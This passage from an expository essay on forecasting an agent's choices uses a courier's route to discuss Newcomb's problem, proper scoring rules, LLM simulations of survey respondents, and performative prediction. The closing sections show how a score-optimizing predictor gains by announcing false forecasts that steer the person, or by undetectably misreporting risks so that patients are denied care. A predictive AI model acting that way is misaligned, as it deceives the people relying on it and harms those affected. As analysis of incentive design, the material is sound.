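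The argument depends on how the predictor works. If it only counts her past choices, or uses the average for all couriers at her depot, it is not modelling her decision today, and the policy view gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. If it fills the box whenever she is more likely to take one box than two, her best policy is to take one box just over half the time, unless the predictor also punishes deliberate randomizing. An agent that expects to be predicted may therefore have a six-to-four record more because of the predictor's rule than because of its own character.

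### Whether a one-boxing character is stable

The philosopher Alexander Pruss raises a further difficulty in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing* (September 2025). He considers someone who knows that they have the character of a one-boxer. That person also knows that the predictor will have forecast one box, so the million is in the opaque box and the rational choice is to take both boxes. Someone who knows that they have a two-boxing character should also take both, because the opaque box is empty. Discovering that one is committed to principles that recommend one box therefore gives one a reason to go against them, which is not true of principles that recommend two.

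Pruss acknowledges that two-boxing is also odd, in that people who hold two-boxing principles and expect to face the boxes have reason to regret their principles. He gives this little weight, because people would have reason to regret any principle if a madman were torturing those who held it.

Pruss thinks the reasoning about someone who knows their own character should be uncontroversial, but it depends on character settling the prediction. If the predictor goes by character alone, it will miss a one-boxer's rare lapse, h and f will both be 1, and evidential decision theory will support his conclusion. A predictor that can also foresee lapses will have left the box empty before most of them. Knowing one's character then does not reveal what is in the box, and reaching for the second box is evidence that the first is empty. A supporter of the policy view can add that someone who takes both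 boxes on discovering their one-boxing character never had that character.

The courier has less to discover about her own character, since taking one box six times out of ten doesn't show a firm disposition either way. If the predictor knows only her 60 percent tendency and fills the box with that probability, the expected value today is $601,000 for taking both boxes and $600,000 for taking one. Pruss's argument then applies to her too, though she can't be sure of finding the million. If the predictor can tell which way she is leaning today and she can't, the evidence favours taking one box.

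## Scoring the forecast, and when the choice of branch makes no difference

Two of the predictors in Newcomb's problem had a *hit rate*, or share of correct forecasts, of 60 percent, but only one of them gave the courier a reason to take one box. Predictors with the same hit rate can therefore differ in ways that affect what the courier should do. The hit rate also can't be used to score a probability directly, because a forecast of 0.6 for the bridge is neither right nor wrong when the courier takes the tunnel.

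### Three ways to grade a forecast

Suppose the courier takes the bridge with probability 0.6, independently each morning, and nothing else the predictor can observe improves the forecast. A predictor who always guesses "bridge" has a hit rate of 0.60. A predictor who guesses "bridge" on a random 60 percent of mornings, like the inspector who chose where to wait that way, has a hit rate of only 0.52, because each "tunnel" guess has only a 40 percent chance of being right.

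The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the bridge as 1 and the tunnel as 0, so lower is better. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same squared error for imitated coin tosses. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if she takes the bridge and 0.36 if she takes the tunnel. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. For the same forecast, it is 0.51 if she takes the bridge and 0.92 if she takes the tunnel.

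Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to state whatever would score best instead of what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score intended to remove this incentive. His version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice those used here. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the actual forecasts must have distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones to some extent.

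### Why the true probability scores best

If the courier takes the bridge with probability p and the predictor states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The predictor controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The second term comes from the courier's own variation. With p = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. A forecast of 1 for the bridge adds 0.4², which raises the expected score to 0.40, even though the bridge is the more likely route.

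| Stated probability of the bridge | Hit rate | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.984 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | infinite |

A predictor who states 0.9 gets more predictions right than one who claims complete ignorance and states 0.5, but does worse on both the Brier score and the log score.

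A scoring rule is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) name the Brier and log scores as the most popular strictly proper rules. The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below one half. All these results assume that the forecast doesn't affect the courier's choice.

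### When the Brier score and the log score disagree

For this courier, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 have the same expected Brier score, while the log score slightly favours 0.5. The two scores differ much more for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event with a true probability of 0.001. Forecasts of 0 and 0.002 are equally far from that probability, so they have the same expected Brier score. Under the log score, the expected penalty for 0 is infinite because the event will sometimes happen, while the penalty for 0.002 is barely worse than for the true probability.

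The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking of real forecasters. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 of whether the sun would produce a flare of at least a certain size the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but a worse log score, infinite against 0.587. A single forecast of zero probability for an event that then happens makes the log score infinite, however good the other forecasts are.

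The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to treat a single misplaced zero as "an unforgivable sin". A predictor of the courier can easily avoid the problem by using the rule of succession. After ten bridge mornings and no tunnel mornings, the rule gives the bridge a probability of 11/12, whereas the raw frequency would give 1. The rule never gives a forecast of 0 or 1, so its log score is always finite.

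*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that there is no generally accepted reason to prefer one strictly proper scoring rule to the others. If one of the forecasts is exactly right, all of these rules give it the best expected score, and they differ only in how they rank imperfect forecasts.

### Ties between branches

Sometimes the choice of branch doesn't affect accuracy. This can happen for several reasons, and what would make one branch more accurate than the other depends on the reason.

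#### An even split

If the courier takes each route with probability exactly one half, every method of predicting the route is right half the time, as it was for the inspector in matching pennies.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, certainty about the bridge and certainty about the tunnel both have an expected score of 0.50. The forecaster can instead give each route a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.25. If roadworks lower the value of the bridge by 0.5, and the courier follows the logit rule with a noise parameter of 1, the courier takes the tunnel on 62 percent of mornings, so the tunnel becomes the better route to name.

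A predictor who has seen the agent take the bridge five times and the tunnel five times knows much less than one who knows that p, the probability of taking the bridge, is one half. With a uniform prior, the central 95 percent credible interval for p still runs from about 0.23 to 0.77. The two routes are equally good guesses given what the predictor knows, although one of them is probably more likely in fact. If the agent takes the bridge the next morning, the forecast for the bridge rises to 7/13, or about 0.54, and the bridge becomes the better guess.

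#### Different probabilities, same named branch

Two predictors can have the same hit rate even when they state very different probabilities, as the table of scores shows for every forecast above one half. They can also have the same hit rate when one knows more than the other. Suppose the courier has a tall load on half her mornings, and takes the bridge 70 percent of the time with a tall load and 50 percent of the time without one. A predictor who sees the load and one who doesn't can both name the bridge every day, and both will be right 60 percent of the time. If they state probabilities instead, the expected Brier score is 0.23 for the one who sees the load and 0.24 for the other.

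Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, found a tie like this in a model of how people play unfamiliar games. In the model, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players give the best reply to random play, and higher-level players give the best reply to a mix of the levels below them. One adjustable number sets the average level. Fudenberg and colleagues forecast the model's most likely action in each game, which was the level-1 action for a range of values of that number. Every value in the range produced the same forecasts and errors, so the hit rate could not show which value was right.

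Two average levels can predict the same choice but give it different probabilities. Suppose that in a game with three actions, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice. An average level of 0.5 puts 61 percent of players at level 0, so the model gives the common choice a probability of 0.60. With an average level of 1, only 37 percent are at level 0, and the probability rises to 0.75. With enough data, the Brier and log scores can distinguish these forecasts.

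#### Models that agree wherever anyone has looked

No scoring rule can distinguish between two models whose probabilities have matched on every occasion so far. Before the roadworks, the logit rule and the model of strong daily preferences both gave the courier a 0.60 chance of taking the bridge, so they get the same score on those ten mornings and would on a thousand like them.

Only a condition in which the logit rule and strong daily preferences give different forecasts can help tell them apart. After the roadworks, the logit rule gives 0.48 and strong daily preferences still give 0.60. If 0.48 is right, forecasting 0.60 adds 0.12², or about 0.014, to the expected Brier score per morning. That difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between mornings, so the predictor needs about 100 mornings to detect it.

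Some explanations of an agent predict the same behaviour under every new condition, so a forecaster never has to choose between them. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reversed reward function together produce the same behaviour as the originals everywhere.

#### Branches with the same outcome

The predictor may be forecasting an outcome that is equally likely on either route. Suppose a customer wants to know whether the parcel will arrive by nine, and the courier delivers by then on 95 percent of mornings by either route. A forecast of 0.95 is then correct whichever route the predictor assumes, and any weighted average of the forecasts for the two routes is also 0.95.

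This changes if the customer asks about a quarter to nine instead, and the courier makes that on 90 percent of bridge mornings but only 40 percent of tunnel mornings. The overall probability is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

A predictor who assumes the bridge will state a probability of 0.90 and have an expected Brier score of 0.25. The expected score is 0.30 if the predictor assumes the tunnel and 0.21 if the predictor weights the two branches. The predictor may have been using the wrong branch for months without any effect on the scores, because no question had depended on the route.

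### When the more accurate forecast changes no decision

A forecast can also be more accurate than another without being more useful. Suppose a colleague has to meet the courier as she leaves the crossing, and must choose a place to wait before knowing her route. If the courier takes the tunnel and the colleague is at the bridge, the miss costs 30. If she takes the bridge and the colleague is at the tunnel, it costs 10. With a 0.6 probability of the bridge, the expected costs are

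wait at the tunnel: 0.6 × 10 = 6

wait at the bridge: 0.4 × 30 = 12

The colleague should wait at the tunnel, even though the courier will probably take the bridge, because waiting at the bridge is better only when the probability that the courier takes it is above 0.75.

Suppose one predictor gives the bridge a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3. Their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.33, so the first is more accurate. But both forecasts are below 0.75, so the colleague goes to the tunnel either way. The difference in accuracy has no value for this decision, though it would matter to a colleague for whom both misses are equally bad.

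The reverse also happens. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same hit rate because both make the bridge the more likely choice, but this colleague would go to a different place depending on which forecast they used. If the true probability is 0.6, relying on the 0.9 forecast raises the colleague's average loss from 6 to 12.

### Costs that differ between mistakes

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that someone who trusts a probability should act on it when it exceeds the *cost ratio*. Here, the colleague's ratio is the cost of waiting at the tunnel for nothing divided by the sum of the two costs, which is 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25. The tunnel has a probability of 0.4, so the colleague should go there.

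The hit rate is the special case in which both kinds of error count equally. Flores and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most applications. In prostate cancer screening, for example, a missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment with lasting side effects. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that the hit rate was the most common measure at two of them. Strictly proper scores were rare at all three.

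Their analysis also gives the Brier and log scores a practical meaning. Many people may rely on the same forecast but have different cost ratios, each acting when the probability exceeds their own ratio. The Brier score is proportional to their average loss if every cost ratio from 0 to 1 counts equally. The log score gives extra weight to ratios near 0 and 1, where one mistake is far worse than the other. It therefore heavily penalizes assigning zero probability to something that then happens, since someone who would lose everything in that unlikely case needs to know that it is possible.

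A group of medical statisticians objected that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging only over a plausible range. If the colleague is sure that the cost ratio lies between 0.2 and 0.3, such a score would treat bridge forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3 as equally good, because the corresponding tunnel probabilities, 0.4 and 0.7, lead to the same action throughout that range. The score would therefore suit this colleague, but it would be a poor way to score forecasts published for strangers, whose cost ratios may lie outside the range.

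### Keeping wishes out of the probability

The predictor's preferences help determine how bad each wrong guess would be, and so where the colleague should wait, but they are not evidence about where the courier will go.

A predictor who overstates the probability of the tunnel for fear of missing the courier there counts that fear twice, because the loss of 30 already accounts for it. Suppose the true probability of the bridge is 0.8. The expected loss is then 6 for waiting at the bridge and 8 for waiting at the tunnel, so the colleague should wait at the bridge. If the predictor states 0.7 instead, the calculation gives 9 and 7, and the colleague goes to the tunnel, which raises the true expected loss from 6 to 8.

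Other people may rely on the forecast too, and the same error can harm them more or less than it harms the predictor. An honest probability lets each of them weigh the possible errors for themselves, but a shaded one already reflects someone else's weighting, which they can't remove without knowing the size of the adjustment. The same problem arises when a predictor shades the forecast toward the bridge because they hope the courier will take it. In either case, shading by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score each morning.

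The best objection is that no forecast is free of values. A predictor never knows the true probability and has to choose among imperfect models, and the ranking of those models depends on the scoring rule. Selten criticized the log score for implying a value judgment about small probabilities. If the predictor picks a model by its log score because surprises at the tunnel are harmful, then the predictor's preferences have influenced the forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, recommends choosing a scoring rule that relates to the decision at hand.

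This objection is correct, and with only ten mornings of data the influence could be noticeable. But the values involved are about which errors are most important to avoid, and their influence disappears with enough data and a model that can represent the truth, because every strictly proper rule then leads to the same probability. A wish that the courier would take the bridge continues to distort the forecast, however much data there is, if the predictor keeps adding it. Choosing the scoring rule before seeing which model it favours also makes it harder to disguise a wish as a choice of method.

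Preferences can have more influence on a forecast when the evidence is tied. If a courier has split evenly between two routes and a predictor has to name one, the predictor can name the preferred route without lowering the expected number of correct predictions, as long as the stated probability stays at 0.5. When announcing a forecast changes what the courier does, there may also be several forecasts that would each come true if announced, and accuracy alone can't decide between them.

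### Irreducible error and completeness

A predictor who is wrong on 40 percent of mornings might be doing badly or as well as anyone could. *Irreducible error* is the expected error of the best possible rule that uses a given set of facts. For the courier, if the predictor knows only the condition and p is 0.6, the irreducible error is 0.24 on the Brier score.

Fudenberg and colleagues use it to define the *completeness* of a model:

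completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as always predicting 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same ratio in an earlier version of this paper, which gave 13 percent for the best model of imitated coin tosses. The updated version gives 24 percent.

For the courier, the naive error is 0.25. The counting forecast of 7/12 has an expected error of 0.2403, so its completeness is

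(0.25 − 0.2403) / (0.25 − 0.24) = 0.97

The counting forecast barely improves on stating 0.5, but it is almost as good as a forecast from the known facts can be. If the height of the load fully determines her route, and the predictor can measure it, the irreducible error falls to zero and the completeness of the same forecast falls to about 4 percent. A completeness near 1 therefore means that better use of the known facts will not help much, though collecting other facts might.

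Fudenberg and colleagues found a real case of this in data from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave a squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat gains and losses differently, reduced it to 67.38. The best rule based only on the lottery, which the researchers estimated from the average answer to each one, had an error of 65.58, so prospect theory was 95 percent complete. Most of the remaining error came from differences among the students, which a model that gives everyone the same forecast cannot capture. The 95 percent is approximate, because the estimates have standard errors of 3 to 4.5, more than the gap between prospect theory and the best rule.

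Comparing raw errors across tasks can also mislead, because the lowest possible error differs between tasks. The model with levels of reasoning mispredicted 49 percent of choices in one set of games and 44 percent in another, while the best possible forecasts mispredicted 41 and 34 percent. The model's completeness was about the same in both sets, at 68 and 67 percent, so its lower raw error in the second set doesn't show that it suited those games better.

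A nearly complete model may be flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) tests for this by generating random data that meet a few basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and measuring how well a model fits them. Prospect theory fits most of the random data well with only three adjustable numbers, so its success on the real data is less impressive than it looks. The model with levels of reasoning fits the random data badly and the real data much better, which suggests that it captures something specific about how people play.

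When two models are equally accurate, one way to choose between them is to compare how many patterns each could have fitted. The model that could have fitted fewer could more easily have been wrong, which is some reason to trust it in a new condition, but the two scores remain equal until such a condition arises.

### Simulations of 1,052 people

The courier's predictor knows almost nothing about her except her choices. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how much a forecaster gains by knowing a person well. An AI system interviewed 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered a long social survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated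 everything except the interview.

In the current version of the study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 uses information about one participant to predict answers it has not seen that person give. The table shows how often each method matched the participant's original answer on the social survey.

| Method | Answers matched (percent) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
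| Language model, demographic facts | 60.4 |
| Language model, other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Language model, interview | 69.4 |
| Language model, interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| Smaller model trained on the task, interview and survey answers | 75.2 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5 |

A hit rate of 60.4 percent is only 1.1 points above the 59.3 percent that a forecaster can reach without knowing anything about the individual, by the equivalent of always naming the bridge. Together, the interview and the survey answers added about 12 points to that baseline. Park and colleagues found that most of the interview's benefit remained when they randomly deleted 80 percent of the interview.

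The smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, had an advantage over the others because it had trained on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. A conventional program with the same advantage reached 72.6 percent using demographic facts and survey answers but no interviews. Park and colleagues had not planned the combined and trained versions when they preregistered the study. After the group had designed the study and collected the data, three of them, including Park, founded a company that develops simulations of people.

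#### No gain in the economic games

Knowing more about the participants did not improve predictions of their choices in games where they divided money, trusted a stranger with it or contributed to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so their choices had some regularity that the predictions missed.

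Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players who are too rational, meaning that they choose closer to the most profitable option than people do. The richer information did not reduce this tendency. The trained model had a smaller error, 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and its players contributed too much rather than too little.

People's self-reports therefore predicted their other opinions much better than they predicted what people did with money. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing self-reports with observed behaviour, the one kind of evidence the courier's predictor already has.

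The simulations also varied less than the people did. The spread of the simulated answers was 70 percent of the real spread with demographic facts alone, and 87 percent with the full information. Rewarding hits encourages this, because a forecaster gets the most hits by predicting that the courier will take the bridge on all ten mornings. Each of those forecasts is reasonable on its own, but together they leave out the tunnel, which the courier sometimes takes.

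### Why self-agreement is not a ceiling

The participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, but self-agreement can understate how accurate the best forecaster could be, as it can in perception experiments. The courier takes the bridge on 60 percent of mornings, so on two mornings picked at random she takes the same route with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. A predictor who always names the bridge is right 60 percent of the time. Her own choice on another morning is a worse predictor because it also varies at random.

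Researchers who compare models with brain recordings face a similar problem. If half the variation in a recording is a response to what the person saw and half is noise, two recordings have a correlation of 0.5. A perfect model of the response would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with either of them. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often mistake the correlation between recordings for the highest correlation a model can reach. Even the corrected methods in common use underestimate that limit in some settings, for example when the response itself changes between recordings.

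We can calculate a rough range for the survey, like the one given earlier for two-way questions. Suppose each participant answered independently on the two occasions, with the same probabilities. If the answers to a question agree with probability x, then the most likely answer has a probability between x and √x, however many options there are. With x = 0.795, the best possible hit rate is between 79.5 and 89 percent.

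The true limit could be lower if participants remembered their earlier answers, or higher if their opinions changed during the two weeks. If the range is about right, the best prompted simulation achieved between 45 and 67 percent of the possible improvement over predicting the most common answer, and the trained model achieved between 53 and 79 percent.

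## Forecasts that change what the agent does

In Newcomb's problem, the courier chooses without hearing the forecast. If someone instead tells her at the junction how likely she is to take the bridge, hearing that number may change what she does.

Let q be the announced probability that she takes the bridge, and let her *response function* f(q) be the probability that she takes it after hearing the forecast. A forecast is *self-confirming* if f(q) = q, which means that it is correct once she has heard it. Such a q is a fixed point of f.

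Suppose the courier is partly influenced by the forecast, so that when the predictor announces q, she takes the bridge with probability f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. A forecast of 0.4 is too low, because she then takes the bridge with probability 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 is too high, because the probability is then 0.7. Only a forecast of 0.6 is self-confirming. If she instead ignored forecasts and always took the bridge with probability 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 would also be self-confirming, but announcing it would not affect her choice.

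A predictor cannot learn f from the ten recorded mornings, because none of them included a forecast. It would have to announce different numbers on different mornings, including some that are probably wrong. Announcements of 0.2 and 0.8 would produce bridge probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, and it would take about 40 mornings with each announcement to detect that difference reliably.

Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict *performative predictions*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, gives the examples of stock price forecasts that affect trading and climate forecasts that affect policy.

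### The results of 1954

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast can act in ways that make it false. If the forecaster changes the forecast to allow for their reaction, they will react to the new forecast too, and so on without end.

Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. In the case of a single probability, let f(q) be the probability that the agent acts after hearing the forecast q. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the graph of f starts on or above the line f(q) = q and ends on or below it. If f has no jumps, it has to meet the line somewhere, and the forecast at that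 point is correct.

The argument fails without continuity. Suppose a courier takes the tunnel whenever the announced probability that she will take the bridge is above 0.5, and takes the bridge otherwise. Her actual probability of taking the bridge is then 1 after any forecast of 0.5 or less and 0 after any higher forecast, so no forecast is correct. If her probability of taking the bridge instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

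A predictor who kept correcting the forecast might never find that answer. If the predictor first announces 0.55, the smoothly contrary courier takes the bridge with probability 0.25. If the predictor then announces 0.25, she is certain to take the bridge, and if the next announcement is 1, she is certain to take the tunnel. From then on, the corrections alternate between 0 and 1. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the theorem required such corrections to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. A predictor who knows f can solve f(q) = q directly and announce 0.5 the first time.

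Knowing f is difficult, however. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A correct forecast may therefore exist that no one can find. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

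### Correct forecasts without continuity

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that the predictor can do without continuity if it randomizes. Suppose it announces either 0.49 or 0.51 to the abruptly contrary courier, each with probability one half. She takes the bridge after 0.49 and the tunnel after 0.51. Over many mornings, the forecasts average 0.5 and she takes the bridge half the time, so the forecasts match the outcomes on average. They also nearly pass any test that treats 0.49 and 0.51 almost alike, but an observer who checks the two forecasts separately will see that each is badly wrong.

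Perdomo also proves that a predictor can find such forecasts without knowing f beforehand, by announcing forecasts and observing what happens. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many observations.

But matching the outcomes can be a poor goal. For example, a courier might take whichever route is forecast as more likely, and toss a fair coin if the forecast is exactly 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is then correct, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Every other forecast has a better (lower) score, including forecasts of 0 and 1, which are also correct and score zero. Perdomo proves in general that forecasts can pass every test of whether they match the outcomes and still have the worst expected score available. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, draws attention to the same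 gap between correctness and score.

### When several forecasts would come true

If a courier tends to follow forecasts, more than one forecast can be self-confirming. Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" for people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. A public forecast of a bank run can therefore be correct because depositors believe it, even if nobody could have forecast the run in private.

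Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a response function for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run:

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is self-confirming. Suppose the courier responds to forecasts about the bridge in the same way. A correct forecast of q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.24 for 0.6. A predictor who wants the lowest expected score and will announce only correct forecasts can rule out 0.6, but 0.1 and 0.9 are tied. The courier takes the tunnel nine times in ten if the predictor announces 0.1, and the bridge nine times in ten if the predictor announces 0.9. The predictor therefore has to choose between the two forecasts at random or according to someone's preference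 between those outcomes.

Now suppose the self-confirming forecasts are 0.1 and 0.7. Their expected scores are 0.09 and 0.21, so a predictor who cares only about minimizing the score announces 0.1. If the tunnel takes the courier 20 minutes longer, she loses an average of 12 minutes a morning compared with a forecast of 0.7. This happens even if the predictor doesn't want her to be late, because her choice is more predictable when she usually takes the tunnel.

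Changing the scoring rule can change which forecast the predictor chooses without making that choice neutral between outcomes. Suppose the courier's employer subtracts 0.05 from the predictor's loss whenever she takes the bridge. If forecasts had no influence on her, this would not change which forecast scored best, because the predictor could not affect her route. But with self-confirming forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, the expected losses become 0.085 and 0.045, so the predictor now scores better by forecasting 0.9, which makes her likely to take the bridge. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under any proper scoring rule, the best-scoring self-confirming forecast is always the highest or the lowest one available, so the rule favors some outcomes over others even if nobody intended it to.

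### Why the best score can go to a false forecast

So far the predictor has announced only correct forecasts, but a proper scoring rule does not guarantee correct forecasts when they influence what the agent does. The table shows what happens if the courier's response to a forecast q is f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. The expected Brier score is again the squared error plus her own variation, which is now f(q)(1 − f(q)).

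| Announced probability | Her actual probability | Squared error | Her own variation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. Announcing certainty lowers this to 0.20, even though she will still take the tunnel one morning in five. Being miscalibrated adds 0.04 to the loss, but the announcement also makes her more predictable, which removes 0.08. The log score rules out a forecast of 1, but some exaggeration still gives a better expected score than honesty. The best announcement is about 0.82, which makes her actual probability about 0.71.

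Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some response function that has only one self-confirming forecast but gives a better score to a different forecast. They also show that under fairly mild assumptions about how response functions vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

The error is smaller when the forecast has less influence. If each extra percentage point in the forecast raised the courier's probability by a quarter of a point instead of half, and 0.6 were still self-confirming, the best announcement under the Brier score would be 0.65 and her actual probability about 0.61. In general, under the Brier score, the error in the best announcement is at most the steepness of the response times the announcement's distance from one half. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes,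 the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These cases used randomly generated linear responses, so they do not show how large the errors would be with real people.

### Repairing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues show that with only two outcomes and a limit on how strongly people respond, some scoring rule can bring the announcement with the best expected score as close to the truth as anyone likes. But the penalties under such a rule are very uneven, so the same error might cost a forecaster millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, as when the courier can also take a ferry, no scoring rule can do this.

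Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probability it produces. Suppose the predictor announces the same q on two mornings, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if she takes the bridge and 0 if she takes the tunnel. If the two choices are independent and her response hasn't changed, the average value of

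(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

is (q − f(q))². That is 0 for the honest forecast of 0.6 and 0.04 for a forecast of 1, so the predictor no longer gains by making her more predictable. All self-confirming forecasts get the same expected score, which removes the incentive to prefer 0.1 over 0.7 but leaves open which to announce.

This remedy needs repeated outcomes under the same announcement, which an election or a bank run does not provide. It is also noisy. With a forecast of 0.6, a single pair of mornings gives a value of 0.16, −0.24 or 0.36, although the average is zero.

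### Keeping the forecast private

The simplest remedy is to keep the forecast from the courier until she has crossed the river. Her choice then cannot depend on it, and a proper scoring rule again rewards reporting the true probability. The ten mornings are relevant evidence again, since she heard no forecast on those either.

A forecast kept secret from the courier can still change what she does if someone else acts on it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because of how somebody used it, which need not involve telling the agent. A teacher who privately expects a student to do well may set harder exercises, which help the student improve, or may just mark the same work more generously. A manager who expects the courier to take the bridge might load her van too high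 for the tunnel.

A forecast that nobody uses does not change what the agent does, but it is also useless for decisions. Keeping a forecast private therefore works best for testing a predictor, or for making decisions that cannot affect the agent before it chooses.

### Forecasting what follows from each response

When somebody has to act on the forecast, the predictor can state the probability of the outcome under each action they might take. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing is certain to prevent them. No single forecast is correct, because a high one leads policymakers to prevent the infections and a low one leads them to allow them. But the pair "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers decide.

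A forecast conditional on an action works only if it affects the outcome solely through that action. Suppose the courier takes the bridge with probability 0.9 when her manager gives her a tall load and 0.3 otherwise. These two numbers remain correct whichever load the manager chooses after hearing them. If the manager also tells the courier the forecast, it can influence her directly, and the numbers may be wrong. The actions also need to be specific enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant without specifying the meal. A pessimistic forecast can then lead the diner to choose a cheaper dish.

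Even when actions are correctly separated, ordinary scoring rules can reward lies. In another of Hudson's examples, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One kind of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. If the predictor gives a single forecast, it scores best by forecasting exactly 70 percent, which is just low enough to deny these patients the extra care.

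If the hospital asks for the risk of death both with and without care, an honest predictor reports 90 percent without care and 20 percent with it. The hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected Brier score is 0.16. A dishonest predictor could report 90 percent without care and 95 percent with it. The hospital would then withhold care, and the predictor's expected score would improve to 0.09, because deaths at a 90 percent rate are more predictable than deaths at a 20 percent rate. Nobody would discover the lie, since no patient of this kind would receive the care.

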